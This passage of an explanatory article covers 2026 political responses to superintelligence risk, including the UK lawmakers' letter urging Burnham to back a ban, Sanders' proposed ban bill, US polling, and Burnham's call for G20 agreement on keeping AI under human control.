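On 11 September, more than 70 members of the British Parliament wrote to Burnham, calling superintelligence a security threat and asking him to support a ban. BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI* linked their request to the warning of a 10% risk. But Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the Labour politician Alex Sobel had introduced the bill on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, so the posts can hardly have prompted it. The government replied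 that the bill was not the right approach.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders cited the insiders' belief without giving the percentage. He wrote in a post that the people building AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). On 23 September he proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill includes prison terms of up to 20 years (Global News, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*).

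Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) quotes a later speech in which Sanders allowed that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". That argument doesn't require an exact probability, but it holds only if the danger outweighs what people would lose under a ban, including the medical advances that Bostrom counts. The public may prefer a milder policy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

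Burnham later argued for international action on other grounds. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that he told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement in 2027. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports supporting evidence from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Researchers can test that finding as new systems and methods appear, but they currently have no way to test whether Hubinger's 10% is right.
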